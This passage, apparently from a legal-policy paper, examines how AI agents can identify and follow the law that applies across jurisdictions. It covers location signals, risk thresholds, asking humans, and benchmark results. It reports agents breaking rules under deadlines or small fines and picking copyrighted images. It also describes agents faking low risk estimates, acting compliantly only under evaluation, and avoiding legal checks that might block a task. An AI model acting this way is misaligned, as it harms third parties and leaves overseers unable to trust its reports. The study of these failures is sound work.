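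If the browser runs in a data centre, her phone sends the instruction from London to the deployer's server, which starts a browser in Virginia and connects it to the exchange. The deployer can see that the instruction came from London, but the exchange sees only a connection from Virginia. Asking the browser for a more precise position won't help, because the machine has no satellite receiver. Its time zone and language won't help either, because the deployer sets them.

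If the browser runs on her own device, as Comet does, the exchange receives that device's address. The address gives the right location if the device is her phone on the hotel's Wi-Fi. But if she has left the agent running on a laptop at home, the address places her in Nevada, and the exchange blocks the trade although she is in London. The agent may also send screenshots to the deployer's servers. If the task involves customer records, the location of those servers could then matter as much as the browser's, because the limit may forbid sending the records abroad.

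An agent can also pass work to other agents. Suppose hers runs in Ireland and hands the purchase to a specialist agent that another company runs in Singapore. The specialist agent uses an ordering service in Oregon, which contacts the exchange. The company in Singapore receives a request from Ireland, the ordering service one from Singapore, and the exchange one from Oregon. None of them learns that the buyer is in London unless the first agent includes this and the later ones pass it on. If each company applies the rules of the place its request came from, they will check the purchase against the rules of Ireland, Singapore and Oregon, but not against British law.

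Developers have built some of the tools needed to pass on this information. By 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered web search tools with an optional setting for the user's approximate city, region and country. The setting is meant to make search results more relevant, so an outdated value does little harm. But if an agent used the same setting to decide whether a bet was legal, an outdated value could lead to an offence.

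OpenAI's ChatGPT agent also began signing its web requests in 2025 so that websites could recognise it. The signature doesn't include the user's location, but a site can tell from it that the IP address may be a poor guide to where the user is, and can then ask.

Without such a signature, a site may mistake an agent for someone hiding behind a VPN, because both often connect from data centres. An agent might therefore get past a block that should have stopped its user, or be unable to use a site that its user could lawfully visit.

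It isn't settled whether the user's location or the agent's should count. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that Comet's user is the one accessing Amazon, which suggests that the user's location should count. Utah's age-check rule also refers to where the individual is, so routing a visit through an agent in another state shouldn't change whether the rule applies. In both cases the law would depend on the user's location, which the site can't observe.

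### What better signals and appeals can fix

Defenders of geoblocking can reply that some errors near a border are better than applying one state's rule to everyone, and that the errors are getting smaller. The second claim is well supported for errors about where a user is, because licensed bookmakers already use phones' own positioning instead of relying on IP addresses alone.

Location estimates for satellite connections could improve too. Singla and colleagues propose StarLoc, which would write a Starlink terminal's approximate position into its IP address. In their evaluation of eight regions, using the connection point as the location gave average errors of 275 to 2,203 km, compared with about 6 km for StarLoc. Starlink has enough spare addresses for this but would have to adopt the system. To protect privacy, the operator could also blur or withhold positions in sensitive areas such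 as Ukraine and Iran, which include places where sanctions make an exact position most useful.

Engineers have also been considering more basic changes. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises on the internet's technical design, organised a three-day meeting in December 2025 on how to improve or replace the use of IP addresses for location. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) describes the discussions.

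Small sites may not be able to afford better location signals. Dreamwidth, a blogging service, says that it doesn't know which states its users are in unless they tell it, and that it can't afford a database that would show this. Buying a different database wouldn't help much with mobile users, since the Internet Society notes that all four databases that Nabi and colleagues tested performed about equally badly on mobile networks.

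Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes, as they did at Slack, but they are slower when the error is in another company's database. In August 2025, a network operator who was getting angry phone calls from customers asked why it took a week to correct one block of addresses (quoted in Canady, 2025, *Having Geo-IP issues in the past week or so?*).

Appeals also correct only wrongful blocks. In the million-session example, some of the people behind the 4,950 wrongly blocked sessions will complain, but those behind the 500 sessions that should have been blocked and weren't have no reason to. Even people who were wrongly blocked may not complain if they use AI agents, because an agent that can't open one shop may try another without telling its user.

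More accurate location data doesn't help if the law depends on residence, nationality or the place of damage. An appeal can help with the first two. If Slack closed a user's account after she visited Tehran, she could send proof that she lives in Toronto. But Slack would then be relying on evidence of residence instead of location, and it must already have worked out that the law depends on residence.

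Neither better data nor appeals can settle whether Russian or Ukrainian law governs a sale in Crimea.

When the signal shows the agent's location, such as a data centre in Virginia, measuring it more precisely doesn't help the exchange locate the user. The deployer could fix this by sending the user's location with each order. The exchange would need some way to check that location, because a deployer that earns money when purchases go through has a reason to report a place where the purchase is allowed.

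## Predicting the law and asking when unsure

Companies often have to act before courts have settled the law, and their lawyers seldom tell them to wait. The lawyers read statutes and cases, estimate how a court would rule, and say how sure they are. An AI agent could do the same when it isn't clear which jurisdiction's law applies. It would go ahead with acts that are very probably legal, refuse those that are probably illegal, and refer the cases in between to a person.

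Predicting the law uses evidence that the other views ignore. An agent that obeys the strictest law refuses whether a ban is almost certain to apply or barely possible, and an agent that follows one home law ignores foreign bans however likely they are to apply. A forecast can also account for uncertain facts. A database that gives the right American state 80% of the time is a poor basis for a fixed rule, but an agent can combine that 80% with its uncertainty about the law. It can also make a forecast as soon as a new question arises, before anyone has written a rule for it.

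### The law-following AI proposal

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter give the fullest account of how an agent might do this. They propose that legislatures impose duties on AI agents directly and require developers to build agents that comply. Anyone deploying an agent in government and some other high-stakes settings would first have to show that it follows the law. They are less sure what to require of private companies.

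Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect agents to read the laws themselves, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. They leave much of the design open, and two questions on their research agenda are especially relevant to contested law.

The first question is how an agent should judge whether an act is legal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, and in some cases the law may have no answer. Alternatively, it could predict how a court would decide, which ties it to an institution with recognised authority to settle disputes. Relying on these predictions would give judges a lot of power, since one trial judge's mistake could change the behaviour of every agent in the country. The proposal therefore suggests that a randomly chosen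 panel of trial judges hear such disputes first.

The second question is when an agent may do something it predicts may be illegal. *Law-Following AI* answers "probably not 'never'", because it can be hard to predict how a law applies and because legal systems need some disobedience to evolve. It doesn't suggest a probability threshold. Kolt and colleagues include this question among their design decisions, as a choice between probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees. Nobody can guarantee compliance with a law whose meaning is unsettled, so someone has to decide how likely compliance must be.

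### Predicting a court

American federal judges have long made such predictions. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court held that federal courts must apply state law where no federal law governs. If the state's highest court hasn't decided the question, the federal judge predicts how it would rule. Lawyers call this prediction an "Erie guess".

In *Predicated Predictions*, Clerkin (2021) studied an especially difficult kind of Erie guess, in which a federal judge predicts that a state's highest court will abandon its own precedent. He found 97 of them. State courts later confirmed 46, rejected 21 and had not yet addressed the other 30. The judges were right in 69% of the resolved cases, or 47% of all cases if the unresolved ones count as failures. Predictions that a court will follow its precedents should be right much more often.

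State courts took about eight years on average to confirm or reject a prediction. Some of the rejected predictions were about choice of law. In 1990 a federal appeals court predicted that Florida would stop applying the law of the place where the parties made their contract, but Florida's highest court kept that rule in 2006. A similar prediction about Alabama stood for 25 years before the state's highest court rejected it.

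Accuracy also varied with the judge's reasons for a prediction. State courts confirmed 49% of the predictions based on a change of law in nearly all other states. The figure rose to 67% when the precedent was also very old, and fell to 45% when the judge added a policy argument. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an agent should give little weight to its own opinion of what the law ought to be.

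An agent should also ignore anything that could change the outcome of a case without making its conduct legal. *Law-Following AI* would not let it consider that it could bribe or intimidate a judge, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to grant a pardon. For the same reason, an agent should ignore the chance that nobody will sue.

Michael Dorf, a law professor whose work Clerkin discusses, also objects to predictions that add up the known views of individual judges, because they make the law look like the judges' personal preferences. An agent could easily make such predictions by reading everything a judge has written. This might be the most accurate method for Kalshi's sports contracts, but the agent's view of what is legal would change whenever a judge retired.

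These limits don't cover lawful ways of influencing the result, such as choosing a lenient court in a contract or buying through a seller in another state. Lawyers routinely do this for clients. But an agent could try thousands of arrangements until it found one that a court would probably accept and no legislature had intended. The online version of *Law-Following AI* asks how lawmakers could find and close such loopholes quickly.

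Glassman's *Making State Law in Federal Court* rejects prediction and argues that federal judges should use their independent judgment when state precedents give no clear answer. This argument is weaker for AI agents because, unlike judges, they have no authority to decide the case.

Some legal questions never reach a court. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of rules that bind the US government but are unlikely ever to be litigated. Private agents will meet many more such questions, because hardly anyone sues over a €20 purchase. The agent can still try to predict how a court would rule, but it may have no similar rulings to learn from.

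Even a perfect prediction may not help when courts in different places would disagree. An agent could correctly predict how Texas and New York courts would each treat a telehealth prescription for abortion pills and still not know whether to send it. Someone has to decide which court's ruling the agent should predict.

### Calculating the risk

Suppose an agent is about to send a customer list to a supplier, and the laws of three countries might apply. The agent estimates how likely each law is to apply and, if it applies, how likely it is to forbid the transfer. The agent uses the fines in a later comparison.

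| | Law A | Law B | Law C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it applies | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that it forbids the transfer if it applies | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance that it applies and forbids the transfer | 6% | 24% | 9% |
| Fine | €1,000 | €2,000 | €50,000 |
| Expected fine | €60 | €480 | €4,500 |

First, suppose the question is whether the transfer breaches a confidentiality agreement. This is private law, so a court will apply exactly one of the three laws to it. Since no two of them can govern together, the agent can add the chances:

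(0.6 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.39

The risk of illegality is 39%. An agent that considered only law A, the law most likely to govern, would have estimated the risk at 10%.

Now suppose the question is whether the transfer breaks data protection law. This is public law, so several countries' rules may apply at once, or none may. If the three laws are independent, the agent works out the chance that none of them forbids the transfer and subtracts it from 1:

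1 − (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.35

The risk that the transfer is illegal is now 35%. It is lower because two or three laws might forbid the transfer at once (a chance of about 4%), and those cases count only once toward the risk.

The two results are close only because both calculations use the same percentages, even though the percentages mean different things in each. In the private case they must add up to 100%, because one law must govern, but in the public case they don't have to. For example, if the three laws in the public case had chances of 90%, 80% and 70% of applying, the risk would be about 88%. The agent therefore has to classify the legal question before choosing a formula, much as a court classifies an issue before choosing a law.

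Independence is also a strong assumption. All three data protection laws may depend on the same disputed point, such as whether the list counts as personal data, in which case the bans would tend to apply together. Depending on how much they overlap, the risk could be from 24% to 39%.

### Thresholds and penalties

The agent then needs a rule for acting on the result. The simplest is a threshold, such as never doing anything with more than a 20% chance of being illegal. The agent would not send the list under either calculation.

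A single threshold applies equally to a late tax form and a fraud, so the deployer can set lower thresholds for more serious laws. This fits the priority that *Law-Following AI* gives to foundational laws.

Small risks also add up for an agent in a way they don't for a lawyer advising on one deal. An agent that performs 1,000 acts, each with a 5% chance of being illegal, will break the law 50 times on average. If all 1,000 acts depend on the same undecided question, it will break the law either 1,000 times or not at all.

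Instead of using a threshold, the agent could weigh the expected fines against the value of the deal. In the example, the expected fines add up to €5,040. Law C accounts for nearly nine tenths of this, though it is the least likely to apply. If each broken law brings its own fine, the total is the same whether one law governs or several can apply, so the agent doesn't have to choose between the two formulas. This method takes account of how serious each violation is, but an agent using it would approve the transfer if the deal were worth €6,000, despite a 39% chance that the transfer is illegal.

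An agent that obeys the law only when the penalty outweighs the gain reasons as the "AI henchmen" in *Law-Following AI* would. *Law-Following AI* compares them to a drug smuggler who drives within the speed limit only because being stopped would be bad for business. If the agent also discounts each fine by the chance of getting caught, it will break laws that are hard to enforce. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead take what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view", accepting the law as a standard for its conduct and not just avoiding sanctions.

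Defenders of forecasting can answer this objection without ignoring penalties. The agent could use penalties only to rank laws by seriousness, and apply a lower threshold to the more serious ones. It would never weigh a fine against its principal's profit or consider whether anyone would notice a violation. A ranking seems much better than a sum of fines, because fines are a rough guide to seriousness and adding them up would reproduce the over-compliance that heavy penalties already cause.

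### Reasons not to look

A risk threshold can discourage an agent from checking the law. Suppose an agent may accept a 5% risk of breaking the law and, before doing any research, estimates a 4% chance that a foreign law forbids a purchase. If it looks up the law, it will find a ban 4% of the time and have to refuse, whereas it can always buy if it doesn't look. An agent trained to complete tasks therefore gains from not looking, just as *Briskin* gives companies a reason not to find out where their users are.

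The agent could also look and then report 4% when its estimate is 7%. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", where an agent obeys the law under evaluation and breaks it when oversight weakens. A probability that the agent reports about its own plans would be easy to fake, since nobody can check a single forecast against a ruling that may never come.

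Even an honest agent may not notice that it is missing a fact. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a paper on AI systems that decide claims for government benefits, attributes much of the harm they cause to deciding before the facts warrant it. Most benchmarks don't test for this because they provide all the relevant information.

The deployer can reverse the incentive by setting a high default risk for any law the agent hasn't checked. If the default is 30%, the agent has to research the law to get the risk below 5%. The deployer can also take the judgment away from the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal interlock", software that checks each act against a set of legal clauses before the agent takes it, whatever the agent's goal. The interlock guards against wishful estimates but doesn't restrict anything the clauses omit, and drafters are likely to miss new disputes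 about whose law applies.

### Asking a person

The interlock can allow an act, deny it, forward it or escalate it, and only escalation takes the responsible person's time. *Acting with AI* (2026) would have agents ask more often. Before any act that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences, the agent would describe its plan and get confirmation. Read literally, this rule covers nearly every email and purchase.

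People who have to answer that many questions stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

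Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful about their own legal risk. But dangerous commands are easier to recognize than illegal purchases.

In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that a deployer could do better by having its agent ask one question about the whole task, such as whether it may send customer data outside the EU, instead of asking about every file.

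The person may not know the answer either. The Nevada resident in London can't say whether federal law displaces New York's gambling rules when even federal appeals courts disagree. She also wants to place the bet, so she has a reason to say yes. The agent should ask her only about things she knows, such as where she lives and what she meant by "legal". Questions of law should go to the deployer's lawyers, and the deployer should decide in advance how much risk to accept.

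A single fact can settle which law governs. In the confidentiality example, suppose that fact is where the supplier is based, and the user can tell the agent. The risk then changes from 39% to 10% if law A governs, 80% if law B does, or 90% if law C does. With a 20% threshold, the agent could never send the list without asking, but if it asks, it can send the list whenever law A governs, which is 60% of the time.

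Asking can also shift responsibility. According to *Acting with AI*, a user who knowingly lets an agent work without confirmations may weaken her own claim if something goes wrong. She can't give up anyone else's claim, so the Munich architects could still sue over their archive.

A request for legal guidance may go unanswered. Federal courts can ask a state's highest court to decide a question of state law, but the state court may decline. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges Supreme Court to Rein in Federal Courts’ “Erie Guessing”* (2025) describes two lawsuits against Uber in which the highest courts of California and Washington declined. The Ninth Circuit then predicted state law itself and imposed duties on the company. The foundation, an advocacy group, objects to this, but the judges still had to decide the cases. An agent is usually freer to do nothing, so its deployer can make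 inaction the default when no answer comes.

### Refusing, waiting and reversible steps

Refusing does little harm when there is a lawful alternative, such as another shop. But refusing isn't always safe, because the law may require the agent to act, as the EU's blocking statute sometimes does.

Waiting makes sense if a ruling or an answer is coming soon and the task can be put off. A company might reasonably hold a large transfer for a week while its lawyers check the rules. But state courts took eight years on average to respond to the guesses that Clerkin studied, and few tasks can wait that long.

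A reversible step is often better than either. The Colorado company's agent could have moved the unused files to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them. The Munich architects would probably have noticed their archive was missing and complained, and the agent would have avoided the harm without knowing any German law. An agent can also draft an email without sending it, or reserve a hotel room that its principal can cancel.

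However, a step that the agent can undo in practice may still break the law. If an unlicensed exchange sells someone a betting contract, selling the contract back an hour later doesn't undo the exchange's offence. An agent also can't take back personal data once a supplier has read it. The agent has to ask or refuse before acting in such cases.

### Testing unsettled law

If every agent refused whenever the law was unclear, courts would have fewer chances to clarify it. The appeals courts have ruled on sports event contracts only because Kalshi offered them while their legality was in doubt. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that never contest entrenched readings of the law would create other, possibly harder problems.

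This is a good reason to let people use agents to test the law, but a weak one for letting agents decide to test it. A useful test is open, so that an opponent can bring the question to court, and the person behind it accepts the risk of losing. If an agent makes a legally doubtful purchase and nobody finds out, the law has not been tested. The principal should therefore make the decision, with legal advice, and the agent should carry it out only if the risk falls mainly on the principal rather than on strangers. A company can sometimes get an answer without breaking any law by asking a court to declare its rights in advance.

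### The travelling user

For the Nevada resident in London, the agent doesn't need to make the hardest forecast, which is whether the Supreme Court will side with Kalshi. The British position is much clearer. Any offence would almost certainly be the exchange's, not hers, and the agent can look up whether the exchange has British permission.

If the exchange has no licence, the agent should ask the user whether "only if it is legal" also rules out deals in which only the seller breaks the law. If she says it does, the agent refuses. Even if she says it doesn't, the deployer may not want to help an unlicensed exchange take bets in Britain, and it should settle that in its policy before she asks. Waiting won't help, because the match will be over long before the Supreme Court rules.

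The agent should therefore not buy from an exchange that lacks British permission unless both she and the deployer have accepted that the seller is probably breaking the law. It can offer to place the bet with a licensed London bookmaker instead, because the chance that Nevada law forbids this is probably low enough to accept.

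## How well current models identify and follow the applicable law

Whichever law an AI agent should follow, its model must be able to notice that the applicable law depends on place, identify that law, and follow it even when breaking it would be cheaper or faster. Researchers have tested parts of all three abilities, but no published test appears to cover contested law.

### Noticing that place matters

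The right answer to a question about "unemployment insurance and its coverage" depends on the country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave 60 short prompts like this one, in English and in Mandarin Chinese, to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. An annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's laws or institutions each one assumed.

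Without added instructions, more than half of the models' answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the models were told to give only one answer, 74.5% of their answers to English prompts assumed American law or institutions, and 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese ones. All seven models showed this pattern, regardless of which country their developer was in.

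The second result matters more for agents because an agent filing a form has to use one country's rules, while a chatbot can compare five. The models were in effect inferring users' location from their language, which is unreliable. For example, a Mandarin speaker in Nevada who asks about unemployment insurance probably wants Nevada's rules.

People's real questions usually contain more context than a bare phrase. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 3,077 questions that people had put to chatbots. When a question gave no sign of a country, the answers defaulted to an American perspective about 9% of the time without web search and 13% with it. Only 247 of the questions were about law or the courts, so these figures are not an error rate for legal questions. They may also be too low, because the automated judge caught only about three quarters of the failures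 that human annotators marked across all the safety and fairness criteria.

Neither study scored the models on whether they asked the user for a location, which is what Wang and Suresh recommend.

### Identifying the applicable law

Models now know a lot about the law of individual places. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 385 sets of facts that don't mention a country and gives the legal result for each in China, California and Germany. In one, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

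The test had three kinds of question. The model had to answer for one named place, pick the option that gave the right result for all three places, or match each place to a result from a list.

| Model | One named place | Right option for all three | Matching each place to its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
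| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the rules but have trouble matching them to the right legal system. That may be partly true, but the answer format may explain some of the failures behind the two lowest scores, those of GPT-5.6 and Gemini. Both models usually got either all three places right or all three wrong, whereas a model that confused German with Californian law should still get China right. The researchers also kept only questions on which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model agreed, and the next versions of two of these models are unlikely to have lost what their predecessors had learned about the law.

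The same filter probably inflates the scores in the first column, because it removed questions that models found hard. Even there, the models often cited the wrong legal sources. The four models scored between 46 and 61 on a 100-point measure of how well their citations matched the correct ones. An agent that reaches the right result but logs the wrong statute will be hard to audit.

Models' knowledge of the law also varies by place. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on 100 everyday legal problems, each set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models invented or misdescribed law at significantly different rates between the cities. They are too old for those rates to matter now, but the study found a useful warning sign. The researchers asked every question ten times, and the less often a model repeated its most common answer, the more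 likely that answer was to be wrong. An agent could check its own answers this way before acting.

These tests supply all the relevant facts, which clients rarely do. *DLawBench* (2026) instead scores models on legal consultations that run over several turns. GPT-5.5 came first on the Chinese-law cases, but scored only 0.612 on a combined measure of resolving the facts and the legal issues.

All of this concerns what the law of a given place is, but hardly anyone has tested whether models can work out which place's law applies. Developers of compliance tools often avoid the question by choosing the law in advance. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a checker that correctly separated compliant from non-compliant texts in a set of 15, but its developers had chosen the 13 legal instruments it used.

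The closest thing to a choice-of-law test is in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025). Two graduate students in private international law invented 60 cross-border cases, and a model had to decide which courts could hear them under EU rules. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that finding the right court doesn't settle the governing law. A model could therefore score perfectly on the 60 cases and still apply the wrong country's contract law. Kolt and colleagues call it critical to test whether AI systems can determine the applicable jurisdiction.

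These tests exclude contested law by design. Yang and colleagues removed any question with more than one defensible answer, and the two students discussed their disagreements before settling on the reference answers. This is sensible if the aim is an unambiguous score, but it removes the cases in which a jurisdictional limit is hardest to apply.

### Keeping to the law under pressure

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant. An employee wants toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charges $2,800, but the cheapest one with a particular environmental certificate charges $5,200. The model's instructions mention a state regulation on purchases over $1,000. They varied the wording of the regulation and the information about fines, and ran each version 25 times.

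Under identical conditions, the agent chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time, depending on the model. Neither a model's benchmark scores nor its developer's description of its training predicted how well it would do.

These totals overstate lawbreaking because in a third of the versions the instructions say using certified suppliers isn't mandatory, yet choosing an uncertified one still counts as non-compliance. When the instructions said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, its compliance returned to 100%.

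The researchers compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A small penalty can make a prohibition look like a price. This is a practical reason not to give an agent a table of expected fines, besides the objection that such an agent obeys the law only when doing so is to its advantage.

Softer wording also reduced compliance. When the instructions only said that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance fell from 100% to 60%, and GLM 4.7 Flash's from 83% to 19%. An agent that researches foreign law may find it described this way in a news article or a law firm's summary, rather than receive it as an order from its deployer.

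Deadlines reduced compliance the most. With the softer wording, a small fine and an employee in a hurry, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to "follow all applicable laws and regulations regardless of user request", roughly equivalent to a simple jurisdictional limit, restored only Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100%. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS reached 45% and Grok 12%, while three models stayed at 0%. So a rule in the instructions doesn't ensure compliance, even when it is clear which law applies.

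The instruction did help against other kinds of pressure. Averaged over nine tactics, it raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points, but GLM's by only 7. In 96% of violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasons and recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. A deployer could therefore catch many violations by having a second system read the agent's reasons before each purchase. Models also often corrected themselves when asked to double-check.

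The experiment used one rule and one kind of purchase. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those models. The pattern is still a good reason to test any model under time pressure before deploying it.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) studied a rule that agents have to check for themselves. Eleven models, the newest from December 2025, chose images for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 images were copyrighted and half were free to use. The researchers matched the two sets for content and quality, so the agent could tell them apart only by opening each file's description.

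Agents picked copyrighted images even though free ones would have worked. With neutral instructions, they did so about as often as people without legal training. With instructions to respect copyright, the agents were much more likely than the people to use one. Time pressure and some user preferences, such as not caring about licences, led to more violations by the open-weight models.

The benchmark's answers are based only on US law. The free images are National Park Service photographs, which have no copyright in the United States because they are works of the federal government. The US statute doesn't remove protection abroad, so an agent with a perfect score could still infringe copyright by putting one of these photographs on a website for German customers.

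The main evidence on EU law is *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which gave seven models ordinary office requests that an agent could carry out legally or illegally, in areas such as data protection and consumer law. Between 38.1% and 55.3% of their actions were legal. The models are too old for these figures to show how often current models break EU law.

It may still be relevant that adding the text of the applicable EU law to Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions made almost no difference. But the study tested this on only one model. It also excluded trials in which the agent never used the necessary tool, which were about 70% of trials in the worst category.

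### What developers tell their models

Developers also give their models general instructions about the law. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, barred them from producing illegal content or taking illegal actions. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should weigh the rule of law among many other values and follow relevant laws as a conscientious professional would. Neither document provides a method for choosing between the laws of two jurisdictions.

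Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so Claude may follow it more reliably than a sentence in a deployer's prompt. The toner experiment didn't include any Anthropic models, so it can't show whether this is true.

### A test of contested jurisdiction

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists five things to check about a benchmark: whether its questions resemble real ones, how subjective the answers are, whether they stay correct over time, whether they could leak into training data, and whether a model could game the test. It also describes dependence on one jurisdiction as an inherent limitation of many legal evaluations.

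Contested law makes most of these problems worse. A question written in October 2026 about whether Maryland could enforce its gambling law against Kalshi would have needed a new answer by mid-November. Court opinions are also an imperfect guide to good legal reasoning, because judges often deliberately leave out part of their reasoning.

A test would need questions from all four kinds of contested law: conflicting duties, undecided reach, challenged validity and disputed sovereignty. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a useful rule for finding questions that depend on place. A question qualifies if it could plausibly be asked in several regions and have different correct answers because local rules differ. For contested law, the test's writers would also need to confirm that competent lawyers disagree about which region's rule applies. They should include many questions of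 settled law too, or a model could score well by calling everything unsettled.

The model should get the facts as an agent would, from unsorted IP addresses, billing records and messages. The writers could then change one fact at a time. Moving the agent's browser from Virginia to Oregon should rarely change which gambling law applies to the user, but moving the user from London to Las Vegas usually should.

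Lawyers from each jurisdiction should answer separately, and the answer key should record each position and the authority behind it, including where the lawyers disagree. A model would gain credit for describing the positions accurately and lose credit for presenting a disputed one as settled. The model should have to identify separately which court could hear a dispute, which law would govern the contract, and which criminal or regulatory rules might apply.

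Forecasts need a different kind of scoring. Before a court rules, the model gives a probability p that a particular side will win. Afterwards, the testers score it as

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if that side won and 0 if it lost, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model with no information from after October had given Maryland an 80% chance in the Fourth Circuit. It would have scored 0.04. A model that said 50% would have scored 0.25, and one that said 10% would have scored 0.81. Using rulings that come out after the forecast also stops the answers from leaking into the training data.

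However, there are few such rulings. With 40 independent disputes, a model that guesses the winners at random could easily get anywhere from 35% to 65% right. Adding 50 variations on the Kalshi litigation wouldn't help much, because they would mostly depend on the same point.

The last part of the test would let the model act. The right action depends on which view of the applicable law the model follows, so the testers have to tell it which view to use before they can mark an action as right. The model should be able to go ahead, ask, wait or refuse, and should lose points for needless questions and refusals. Some cases should involve a law like the EU's blocking statute, so that refusing isn't always safe.

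The Nevada resident in London would make a good test case. The testers could tell her agent to follow the law of the place where she is and to wait if that law is unsettled. They would give it her phone's position and have it find out whether the exchange has British permission. If the exchange has none, the agent should refuse, even if she adds that the match starts in ten minutes. Okamoto and colleagues found that this kind of message was the most effective at getting models to ignore a rule. If she flies to New York, the agent should wait, because the courts haven't settled whether that state's gambling law applies to the exchange. If she flies home to Nevada, it should refuse again, but because of Nevada's licensing rules, so the testers would have to check its reasons as well as its decision.

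## Which parts of a limit can be written down, and where the views part

The Nevada resident told her agent to buy the football contract "only if it is legal." To test whether the agent obeyed, the deployer has to turn those words into entries that an engineer can program and an auditor can check. The record below is one way to do this. Some entries need only careful drafting. Others are policy choices, which people could disagree about even if they knew all the facts, and a few can't be settled until a court or legislature acts.

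| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Buy one contract on the named match, for no more than the stake she set | Fixable in advance |
| Whose conduct counts | Hers, the seller's and the deployer's. "Legal" means that none of them commits an offence | Policy choice |
| Connecting factor for British law | Where she is when the agent places the order | Fixable in advance |
| Connecting factor for the American states' laws | Where the bet takes place | Court or legislature |
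| Evidence | Her phone's position for where she is, and an identity document for where she lives. Never the browser's address | Fixable in advance |
| Time of check | When she gives the instruction, and again just before the order | Fixable in advance |
| Candidate laws | The laws of the places where she is, where she lives and where the seller is: Britain, Nevada, and New York with US federal law | Policy choice |
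| What those laws require of the seller | Britain: a licence or financial authorisation. Nevada: a licence. New York: unsettled | Court or legislature for New York, otherwise fixable in advance |
| Rule for conflicts | While she is abroad, the law where she is overrides her home law. If the law where the seller is remains unsettled, don't buy | Policy choice |
| Who may decide | She decides what she meant by "legal". The deployer's lawyers decide how to read the law | Policy choice |
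| Revision | Review after a Supreme Court decision on sports contracts, a final CFTC rule on swaps, or a change in the seller's licences | Fixable in advance |
| Log | Time, city, laws consulted and their versions, rule applied, anyone who approved, result | Fixable in advance |

An agent following this record refuses to buy if the exchange has no British permission, and can offer a licensed London bookmaker instead. It also doesn't buy if the exchange has permission, because nobody knows whether New York may forbid the sale.

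The first entry describes what the agent does and avoids legal labels. American courts disagree about whether this contract is a bet or a swap, so writing "place a bet" would adopt the states' position.

Britain's connecting factor is fairly easy to write down because the Gambling Act covers services that people use in Britain. The American one is harder because nobody has decided where such a bet takes place.

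The revision entry has to specify which rulings can prompt a revision. Four federal appeals courts ruled on sports contracts in 2026, and an agent that changed its answer after each one would have been hard to predict or test. It is safer for a ruling to trigger a review by the deployer's lawyers than to change the agent's behaviour automatically.

*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the log needs to record, for each law, the date on which the provision applied to the act and the version in force when the agent checked it. A legislature can change the law retroactively, and an auditor should be able to distinguish an agent that misread the law from one that read it correctly before the change.

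### A procedure without an answer

Every field in the record has an entry, although nobody knows what New York law allows. This supports the claim that a designer can specify a procedure for the agent to follow even when the legal answer is missing.

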